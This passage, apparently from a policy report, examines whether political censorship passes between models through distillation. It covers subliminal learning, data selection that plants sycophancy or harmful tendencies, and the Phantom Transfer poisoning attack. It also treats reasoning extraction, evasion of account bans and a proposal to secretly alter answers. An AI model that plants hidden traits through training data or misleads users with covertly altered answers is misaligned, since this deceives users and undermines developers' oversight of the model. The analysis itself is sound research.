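| Leaked dataset | China Media Project | Medium: machine labelling for opinion monitoring, with no known foreign model | Partial: outsiders examined the data, but its maker and use are unknown |
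| Monitoring tools and proposals | OpenAI's reports of February 2025, October 2025 and June 2026 | Low: help with code, documents and design | None that the tools were in use |
| "Cyber special operations" | OpenAI | Low: edited reports, with no training data | Partial: matching posts online |

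## Whether political values pass from one model to another

If a developer trains a chatbot on Claude's text to give it certain skills, the chatbot might also pick up Claude's habitual ways of describing governments, protests and elections.

In what follows, a value is a measurable tendency in what a model says or declines to say about politics. The term implies nothing about beliefs. If a chatbot is evasive about famine in Mao's China but frank about famine in Stalin's Ukraine, the gap between its average scores on the two subjects is a value. Showing that a value has passed from teacher to student takes three measurements:

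share transferred = (student after training − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

If the teacher's gap is 50 points and the student's rises from 10 to 20, a quarter of the initial 40-point difference has passed to the student. Comparing only the finished student with the teacher proves little about transfer, because both may have learned the same habit from the same websites.

### Two opposite claims

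One claim is that distilling an American model into a Chinese one passes on the American model's political outlook. For this to happen, the teacher must have a fairly consistent outlook, the text the developer collects must convey it, the student must learn it, and the developer's later training must leave it in place. The opposite claim is that the student keeps the skill while the developer replaces the outlook. This requires that skill and outlook be separable, and that the developer be able to install a new outlook with little effort and without damaging the skill.

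Buyl and colleagues (2026) found that models from different geopolitical settings take different ideological positions. Liu and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the influence of developers' choices and surroundings. But in research reported by Fortune (2026), two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, took positions closer to the Chinese government's when answering in Chinese than when answering in English.

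Waight and colleagues traced this kind of difference to Chinese state media in the training data. Liu and colleagues summarise the work as showing that exposure to such text can lead a model to portray the institutions and leaders promoted by those media more favourably. A Chinese developer who collected Claude's answers in Chinese might therefore import some of Beijing's account of China, which Claude had picked up from the Chinese internet. The claim that distillation spreads an American outlook is therefore weakest for answers in Chinese, the language in which such a developer most needs political answers.

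### Values in the answers themselves

The most obvious way to pass on a political value is to train the student on political answers. *R1dacted* measured how few of these answers are enough by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, on 1,000 reasoning examples with some of DeepSeek R1's censored answers about Taiwan mixed in. It then asked the student 200 other questions about Taiwan.

When the training data included 10 censored answers, the student censored 82 per cent of its replies, and with 30 it censored 95.5 per cent. Most of R1's censored answers are stock statements favourable to China. When the researchers replaced each of the 10 answers with the same stock refusal, the rate rose from 82 to 98.5 per cent, probably because an identical sentence is easier to learn.

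Adding 30 censored answers to the reasoning examples hardly changed the student's skills. The student trained with them scored 43.4 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 41.9 per cent for a student trained on the reasoning examples alone. On a mathematics test, it scored 81.2 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent. This is good evidence that an owner can install a political restriction with few examples and little loss of skill. However, censorship also rose on ten other sensitive subjects, and the student more often skipped its written reasoning when answering ordinary science questions.

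DeepSeek's distilled models, trained on data collected mainly to teach skills, show little of R1's censorship. The company trained six smaller models, four based on Qwen and two on Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 samples from R1. *R1dacted* tested them on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. Each model censored 0.15 to 0.30 per cent of the prompts, or roughly 15 to 30, mostly about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The researchers think the training data may have included a few censored answers.

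R1's most obvious political trait had therefore almost disappeared in its students. The Qwen-based students were nearly as open as the Llama-based ones, so the small Qwen model's Chinese origin is probably not why it learned so readily to censor discussion of Taiwan. The 10 to 30 examples are a better explanation.

A student model can also inherit a trait that its owner presumably did not want. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute said that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT, and attributed this to distillation. V3 could also have learned the name from the many ChatGPT conversations posted online. Either way, V3 did not become as open about China as American models are. It censored 13.4 per cent of the prompts in *R1dacted*.

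A model trained on another model's answers may pick up political language even if the developer leaves out political questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes research that found Communist Party slogans even in R1's answers on non-political subjects. A developer who distils R1 for essays about culture could collect some of those slogans. An American model's habitual phrases could reach a Chinese student model in the same way, although the student model's owner could search for unwanted phrases and delete them.

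### Values in the choice of answers

Developers rarely train on every answer they collect. They discard wrong or clumsy ones, and their choices can shift a student model's behaviour even when the new tendency isn't stated in any of the remaining answers.

Aden-Ali and colleagues devised a method for doing this deliberately in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). It starts with ordinary preference pairs and uses a language model to score them:

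score = [log p(preferred, with trait) − log p(rejected, with trait)] − [log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)]

Here p is the probability that the scoring model would write the answer. "With trait" means the model first receives an instruction describing the trait, such as "flatter the user." Suppose that without the instruction, the preferred answer's log-probability is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and with the instruction it is 6 higher. The score is 6 − 2 = 4, so the instruction strengthens the preference. The developer keeps high-scoring pairs and trains on them without the instruction.

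*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this method to a public collection of 740,000 pairs. The researchers used a small model, OLMo 2, as the scorer and selected 25,000 pairs to transmit sycophancy and, separately, 25,000 to transmit harmful tendencies. Student models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than those trained on a random selection. The effect also appeared in student models that differed from the scorer.

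This matters for distillation between companies because the student's owner controls the selection. A Chinese developer could collect thousands of Claude's ordinary answers, score them with its own model under an instruction to favour the state, and keep the highest-scoring pairs. The student could then learn the developer's outlook from text written entirely by Claude. Nobody has reported doing this, and sycophancy may be easier to transmit than a position on Taiwan.

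One interpretation, in lecture notes from MIT, is that such effects amplify latent tendencies in the student without adding new information. If that is right, selection could strengthen a leaning a model had absorbed from state media, but it could not teach the model the official history of an event it knew nothing about.

### Hidden traits in unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through text with no apparent connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. If this worked between any two models, a Chinese model trained on code written by Claude could pick up Claude's political outlook, even if its developers had deleted every political answer from the training data.

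Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that precede the conversation, which tells it that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
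4. The student, which starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count how often it names the cat.

After training, the student often names the cat more frequently than before. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open-weight Qwen 2.5 7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

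Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The instruction to love cats shifts them by a fairly constant amount:

v = average of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

This shift, v, is called a steering vector. Adding v to a teacher that had no cat instruction produced number lists that passed on the preference. Removing v from a teacher that did have the instruction eliminated nearly all the effect. Training on the lists gave the student a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the student's new behaviour.

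The explanation also accounts for the main limit on subliminal learning, that teacher and student generally need the same starting model. Different models represent concepts differently, so a shift that represents cats in one may represent nothing in another. Blank and colleagues tested this with ten animal preferences and emotions in Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3. A model's own vector reliably made its own trait-influenced text easier to predict. But OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict, so training OLMo on those lists would not push it towards the same trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (November 2026) still describes a shared base model as a condition of the effect.

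The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on its rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix of parameters, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompt. The table shows how often a Qwen student named the wolf after training, compared with 8.9 per cent of the time before.

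| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | "You are Qwen" | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are Qwen" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Using a different system prompt in the test removed most of the effect or reversed it. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. A large developer that retrains all of a model's parameters and then serves it under many different system prompts would have little reason to expect a hidden preference to survive. Cloud told Hasson in Scientific American that the finding isn't necessarily a reason for public concern.

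The most direct political test of hidden transfer comes from CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells customised models to banks and other regulated firms. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted by its founder under the name cgorlla, describes how the company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. CTGT then tested both models with 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a comparable foreign one. Four models from different American companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores.

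On the core political pairs, the teacher model, DeepSeek, had a gap of 45.45 points between its answers about China and its answers about other countries. Each student's gap stayed within one point of its starting model's gap. If the starting models' gaps were close to zero, at most about 2 per cent of DeepSeek's gap passed to any student.

The experiment was meant to test whether censorship passes through unrelated text. Critics in the same discussion replied that finance lessons containing nothing about China could hardly have taught censorship. Their objection misses that purpose, but it does limit the conclusion. So does the small scale, since the company kept only 181 completions for fine-tuning, compared with 10,000 examples in the number experiments. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, adds that CTGT tested a single pair of models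 and did not establish why the censorship did not transfer. The company plans to repeat the test with a Chinese teacher and a Qwen student, whose shared ancestry would make transfer more likely.

In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment towards Stalin, Ronald Reagan and Catholicism between unrelated models, with some caveats. A commenter on the paper preferred to call this subtle generalisation and to keep "subliminal learning" for the effect that does not cross between models. Ordinary prose can contain faint hints of approval that any model could learn from, but only a near-copy of the original model can learn from the trace in a list of numbers.

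The same group developed the method into an attack on training data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack works whichever model writes the data and whichever model learns from it. It also survived 11 defences, including having another model paraphrase every sample. An American company could in theory use a similar attack to sabotage a competitor, by planting an attitude in text it expected the competitor to copy. But the attack's success is not evidence that Claude's everyday coding answers carry a political outlook into DeepSeek.

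Hidden transfer is more plausible within one company's family of models. Alibaba, for example, uses Qwen models to label data for other Qwen models. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tests whether a judge model's preferences can pass through its labels alone, but both the judge and the student are copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. This setup is closer to Alibaba's practice than to Claude grading answers for DeepSeek.

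### Whether safeguards transfer

Anthropic made a related claim about safety in February 2026, when it wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. By September it was saying more firmly that its safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised laboratory distils its models.

A student model cannot learn some of Anthropic's safeguards from Claude's text, such as account bans, identity checks and the separate classifiers that block requests. It can learn from examples to refuse dangerous requests, but the campaigns that Anthropic describes collected mostly coding, reasoning and other technical work. Such work contains few refusals, and a developer would usually delete those few as useless.

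Claude's refusals therefore probably did not transfer in those campaigns, because of what the developers collected. Anthropic cites its own research on how dangerous abilities pass to a student model but gives no figures, and it presents no test of a student trained on Claude's refusals. *R1dacted* suggests that such a student would learn them quickly, since ten stock refusals were enough to teach refusals about Taiwan and the training method works the same way for political and safety refusals.

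Some evidence suggests that a teacher's attitude to harmful requests can pass to a student even when the training data contains no examples of harm. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, towards undesirable behaviour and distilled students from them using only benign data. On 100 harmful test prompts, the students showed part of the behaviour, though the Llama students did so only when their teacher was steered beyond a certain strength. A cautious teacher might pass on some of its caution in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

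The reasoning about safeguards also applies to political openness. If a student model doesn't learn Claude's caution about weapons because its training data contain no conversations about weapons, it also won't learn Claude's frankness about dissidents when the data contain no conversations about them. It is hard to argue that distillation both removes American safety rules and spreads American political values, unless the developer collected political answers and discarded the refusals.

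Openness differs from safeguards in that a model already has some openness from pre-training, whereas developers have to add both kinds of refusal afterward. R1's students were probably open about China because DeepSeek had not trained them to be otherwise. Likewise, a Chinese student model that speaks freely may have learned to do so entirely from its pre-training text rather than from Claude.

The owner also has different incentives for political openness and for safeguards. China's standard requires chatbots to avoid political content that the state prohibits, so a developer has a legal reason to remove whatever openness the student has. The standard also covers terrorism and other dangers, which gives the developer a reason to rebuild some of the lost safeguards. But its tests for these dangers are much less specific than Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons.

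### Restrictions in models that anyone can download

Political values pass much more reliably when someone copies the model itself than when they train another model on its answers, which transfers whatever those answers contain. A company that downloads DeepSeek's parameters gets all the behavior they produce, including the political restrictions. The download does not include the keyword filter on DeepSeek's official service, which runs on DeepSeek's servers.

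*R1dacted* found R1's censorship in the version distributed for local use. The researchers tested V3 through Microsoft's cloud service, so V3's 13.4 per cent censorship rate cannot have come from DeepSeek's own filter. Liu and colleagues also found that open-weight models refused more political requests about China than about other places. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern in the activations, in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Its researchers wrote 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong to measure how much the feature affects the answers.

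The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the spread of open-weight Chinese models embeds Communist Party ideology in foreign systems even if nobody in Beijing intervenes. How much of that ideology a foreign user would encounter depends heavily on the language they use.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has tested Chinese models for state narratives. It asks questions on sensitive subjects and calculates the average percentage of Communist Party talking points that the answers match. Its newest published results on narratives are for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Kimi's answers matched about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The figure in Chinese was about the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored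 Chinese model CAISI had tested.

Earlier in 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models. CAISI added questions before testing Kimi, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Since then CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards, but neither includes a narrative score. The figures for Kimi are now a year old and may not describe current models.

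Kimi came out months after R1-0528 but scored no higher for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Chinese, and CAISI calls it relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. These results contradict a Just Security article's claim that CAISI has found alignment with the party deepening in every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. The article's claim that a locally hosted model still carries party talking points is better supported.

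CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so assessments from elsewhere are useful. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes three from Europe, including one by the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service. The service reported that DeepSeek concealed key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security. This suggests that the restrictions cover more than China's domestic politics, although an intelligence service has its own interests.

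### R1 1776 and the removal of restrictions

Anyone who can download a model can also retrain it. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model can remove its refusals for any purpose. Perplexity made the best-known political example, R1 1776, by retraining DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers to 40,000 prompts about censored subjects. In its own tests, Perplexity found no remaining censorship and no loss of reasoning ability.

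In an outside test, *R1dacted* put all 10,030 of its prompts to R1 1776 and found no refusals and none of R1's stock statements. By that measure, Perplexity had removed the restrictions completely.

Two OpenAI models judged R1 1776's answers less accurate, more often than not, than uncensored answers the researchers had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 rated the original more accurate in 58.2 per cent of comparisons, and o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. The researchers were comparing R1 1776 with their own technique, and neither judge is an authority on Chinese history. Still, the result suggests that the original R1 had kept much of the knowledge it was trained to withhold, and that Perplexity's retraining removed the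 restriction without making the answers reliable.

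## Detecting queries made to build censorship data

The teacher model's owner cannot remove a political behaviour once a student model has learned it. The owner's best chance to interfere is while the requests for training data are still arriving, and it depends on recognising them among millions of ordinary conversations.

### Why one request reveals little

Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that a distiller just prompts a model, and that the prompting looks the same however the output is used. A request to reword a question about a jailed lawyer so that a censor would accept it could come from a developer in Hangzhou, a novelist, or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda.

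Anthropic illustrates the problem with a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any office might send such a prompt, and the pattern became clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Each account in a large campaign can look unremarkable. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 accounts over ten days in 2026. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, and many honest customers send more.

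### Signals that link requests

Distillers usually automate their requests, and a program that inserts each question into the same template produces thousands of prompts with mostly the same wording. Alibaba's program added a fixed instruction to every request. Distillers also tend to ask about a narrower range of subjects than normal customers do, because they want the most valuable training data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

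Other signals come from the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised requests and shared payment methods, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, or dividing work among accounts to get more done and attract less attention. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole business. They report that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams.

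Metadata can connect accounts to an organisation. Anthropic attributed the earlier campaign to Moonshot partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such a match is stronger evidence than repeated wording, since two strangers may well use the same template, but outsiders cannot check it.

Proxy resellers make the account signals harder to interpret. Anthropic tries to trace a reseller's accounts to the organisation behind the requests instead of banning them one by one, but several organisations may use the same reseller. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic found another account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application. A shared payment method may therefore show only that two people buy from the same reseller.

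One company's records may also contain only part of a project. OpenAI notes that threat actors rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages. Zhipu, for example, had another American company's model solve computer security puzzles and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Reports from other companies can show how the work was divided, so the agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers' platforms to compare what they see.

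Distillers respond by spreading their requests more widely. Just Security describes new accounts replacing banned ones within hours, and a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, distillers' systems also switch automatically to another route when one is blocked.

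### What is different about political requests

Someone building censorship data may never need a network like that. A pilot project might require 1,500 rewrites, which would take two and a half minutes at the rate of DeepSeek's July campaign. One employee sending 75 per working day from a single account would finish within a month, with no coordination to detect.

People who study censorship send a similar number of requests, or more. Pan and Xu sent 14,500 requests to most of their models, and Noels and colleagues analysed an average of about 11,000 replies per model. These studies also concentrate on one subject and often repeat the same wording, as distillers do.

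A censor's request for rewrites stands out more than a researcher's plain questions, but some researchers ask for rewrites too. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce thousands of political prompts to bland questions, which OpenAI's detection systems could easily have flagged as an attempt to produce censorship-safe rewrites. The China Media Project's test of the leaked labelling instruction could have looked just as suspicious to a provider. Anyone building a benchmark of censored answers may also need many examples of deflections.

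Journalists and exiles may send similar queries for their own reasons. A newsroom might have a model sort several thousand police notices by political subject, while an exile group might want wording that relatives in China can receive without a filter blocking it. Language and location do little to distinguish these users from a censor's staff. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) mentions that the banned accounts wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but many Chinese dissidents would do both. OpenAI also had the political comments and cartoons that the accounts produced.

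A request's instructions are a better clue to its purpose than its subject is. A request that supplies an approved line and asks for hundreds of replies that follow it, each paired with a frank answer marked as rejected, is probably meant for training a model to deflect. It could still come from a researcher training a small model to study how censorship works, as *R1dacted* did.

### Why most flags can be wrong

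Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile, meaning that distillers control them. A detector flags 95 per cent of the hostile accounts and, by mistake, 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones. The proportion of flags that are right is:

share right = hostile accounts flagged ÷ (hostile accounts flagged + innocent accounts flagged)

The detector flags 950 hostile accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so 950 ÷ 10,950, or 8.7 per cent, of the flagged accounts are hostile. The share is this small, even though both error rates seem low, because innocent accounts outnumber hostile ones by almost 10,000 to one.

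Evidence from linked accounts can greatly raise the share of flags that are right. Suppose the provider acts only when a flagged account shares a payment method with another flagged account, and that this applies to 60 per cent of the flagged hostile accounts but only 0.5 per cent of the flagged innocent ones. That leaves 570 hostile accounts and 50 innocent ones, so 92 per cent of the remaining flags are right, but the provider now misses 430 of the hostile accounts instead of 50.

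The result depends on innocent accounts rarely being linked. A human rights group may pay for all its staff accounts with one card, and its staff may all ask about the same arrests. If 5 per cent of the flagged innocent accounts share a payment method, 500 of them remain flagged and only 53 per cent of the flags are correct.

Collectors of censorship data are also much rarer than distillers in general. The last two rows of the table assume that these collectors control only 20 accounts and that the provider has a detector for them with the same error rates.

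| Accounts the provider is looking for | Evidence required | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, all distillers | Detector alone | 950 | 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000, all distillers | Detector and shared payment (0.5% of flagged innocent accounts) | 570 | 50 | 92% |
| 1,000, all distillers | Detector and shared payment (5% of flagged innocent accounts) | 570 | 500 | 53% |
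| 20, censorship data only | Detector alone | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 20, censorship data only | Detector and shared payment (0.5% of flagged innocent accounts) | 11 | 50 | Under 20% |

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. Suppose 20,000 of the innocent accounts belong to journalists, exiles and researchers who ask political questions in bulk. If the detector flagged 8,000 of these and 2,000 other innocent accounts, its overall false-alarm rate would still be 0.1 per cent, but the rate for this group would be 40 per cent.

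### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In February Anthropic said it had built classifiers for distillation patterns and tools for detecting coordinated accounts. It said it had also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it could require proof of identity after signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Identity checks are one of the few defences that work whatever the subject of the requests, but they are hardest on people who have good reason to stay anonymous.

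The newer defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports Anthropic's evidence that distillers gain more from the full reasoning than from summaries. A student model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries. Claude therefore now summarises its reasoning. Editing the earlier part of a conversation is a common way to get Claude to reveal the full text, so developers with accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot do this with Anthropic's newest models.

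A two-stage classifier blocks other attempts at extraction. According to 许, Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep attempting extraction, and has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, independently of each other, a user who sent 1,000 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of being blocked and charged at least once.

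Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting. It says turning away distillers has cost it meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. That is some evidence of serious effort, since a company that did nothing would have kept these customers.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes operators who had been getting the company's models to reproduce their protected reasoning since early July, without breaking any encryption. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes combining safeguards on individual requests with investigations of whole campaigns. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from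 earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even a 0.2 per cent success rate may be enough for a persistent distiller. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, and then reused the few that worked in a larger campaign. At 0.2 per cent, 12,000 attempts would produce 24 successes. O'Shei objects to hiding the model's reasoning at all, because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

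### What fell by 90 to 99 per cent

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites, as its main result, "early evidence" that the new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. Taken alone, that figure could be read as a fall in every kind of output.

The "10 to 100 times lower" figure that Anthropic gives in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, refers only to the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. A distiller who collected as many final answers as before, but only a tenth of the reasoning, would count as a 90 per cent reduction. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises, so any distillers who had learned to avoid detection would make the reduction look larger than it was.

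The fall is therefore weak evidence about censorship data. A student model can learn from a 200-word deflection, a censorship-safe rewrite or a score under a political rulebook without seeing how Claude arrived at it, because the visible reply contains the complete example. Hiding the reasoning would barely hinder a censor. Bans, identity checks and usage limits could still stop the collection if Anthropic noticed it, but the October figure does not measure whether they have.

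A distiller can also respond to strong safeguards on one model by switching to another. Zhipu gave up trying to collect computer security skills from Claude Fable and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Someone who wanted political rewrites could switch even more easily, since an older model, or one that runs on the developer's own machines, can write an acceptable deflection.

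### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in a September advisory, which recommends that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts to make the data less valuable. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies intend this for high-confidence cases and do not want companies to tell the user.

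The difference between "suspected" and "high-confidence" is large. In the invented example, altering the answers of every flagged account would affect about 10,000 innocent accounts and 950 hostile ones. Requiring a shared payment method would reduce this to 50 innocent accounts and 570 hostile ones.

The argument for secretly altering answers is that openly blocking requests helps the distiller. A block reveals which requests the company has recognised, and an automated system then tries another approach. An altered answer doesn't alert the distiller, who keeps paying for poor data and may train a model on it. The agencies say Chinese developers already test answers for signs of tampering, but testing costs money, and a developer who finds one altered batch has reason to distrust the rest.

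Political answers are harder to test than most. A developer can run code to see whether it works and check a mathematical answer against a known solution, but has no comparable test for an account of a protest. Secretly altering answers is therefore more likely to work against a distiller. But a historian who is wrongly flagged is also unlikely to notice that an answer omits two arrests or gives a wrong date. If the query were blocked instead, the historian would at least know to look elsewhere or complain.

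Innocent people could receive altered answers even when the flag is correct. If Anthropic had altered its replies to Moonshot's accounts, Moonshot would have passed them on to customers who had never heard of the dispute. Researchers comparing models might also record the altered answers as Claude's normal behaviour and conclude, partly correctly, that it was withholding information about China.

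It is also unclear what a company would gain by degrading political answers. Making a frank answer vaguer removes the names, numbers and dates that a censor wants removed, so the censor may be able to use the result as a deflection. Inserting false facts would damage the data more, but the company would be deliberately giving some users false political information. At least for politics, the objection seems stronger than the case for secrecy. A company could openly block the request, or withhold only the reasoning, without changing the content of its model's answers about events.

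In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". In September, it listed blocks, bans, identity checks and protected reasoning among its defences, but not false or weakened answers. Secretly altering answers can meet the February condition only if the company almost never misidentifies who is asking.

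### Making answers harder to learn from

Another approach is to give everyone answers that a person can use but a student model learns little from. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that such defences may look stronger than they are. Researchers usually test the student immediately after distillation, but a real developer would go on to train it against a reward (reinforcement learning). In the paper's tests, this further training overcame some defences that had seemed to work.

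They also found that simple attacks, using data easily obtained from current commercial services, improved a student model's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that recover the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning approximately, as a summary may well do.

This is hard to reconcile with the companies' own results. Anthropic's student lost 8.6 points when it had only summaries, and O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's experiment, students given the exact reasoning stayed ahead even after some reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only a light version of that training, so a longer run might have closed the gap. The disagreement is therefore about how much extra training a distiller can do, and large Chinese developers can do a lot.

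The same weakness probably applies to political text. Degraded examples would slow a developer down but not stop it. The developer could start with the clumsy deflections it received, then improve its chatbot by using its own filter to provide the reward, much as Alibaba did when it trained a small model to be safe without refusing.

Javaheri and colleagues think that batch-level defences, which consider many requests together, could be more effective. This fits the evidence from detection, where the pattern across requests is more informative than any single request. But 1,500 political rewrites give such a defence much less data than millions of coding sessions.

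### Tracing a student's teacher

If detection fails, a provider could still look for traces of its model in the finished student model. One possible trace is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the provider adds to its model's text. Before each token, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two equal groups, and the model slightly favours one, called green. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a student trained on enough of the text may pick up part of the preference.

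Without a watermark, about half the tokens should be green. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 tokens from the student's political answers and finds that 5,200 are green. The distance from the expected number, measured in standard deviations, is:

z = (5,200 − 5,000) ÷ √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 200 ÷ 50 = 4

Chance alone would produce a result this high about once in 30,000 tests. With only 1,000 tokens, the same 52 per cent would give z = 1.26, and chance would produce a result that high about one time in ten. The tester can collect more tokens by asking the student more questions, but the formula assumes that the tokens are independent. Political deflections repeat stock phrases, so 10,000 tokens of them provide less evidence than the calculation suggests.

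One advantage of a watermark for political data is that the tester could look for it only in the student's answers about dissidents and party leaders, where a small number of copied examples might have had a strong effect. Rewording the examples before training would weaken the watermark. The attitudes that Draganov and colleagues planted in training text would be harder to remove, since they survived paraphrasing and transferred between unrelated models. But a provider that marked its answers this way would also influence its honest customers.

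No watermark evidence supports Anthropic's accusation about DeepSeek's political rewrites. A watermark would have given outsiders something to test, but it would not have proved how DeepSeek obtained the text, because Claude's replies also circulate in public posts and in transcripts that resellers sell.

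## What AI companies' rules forbid

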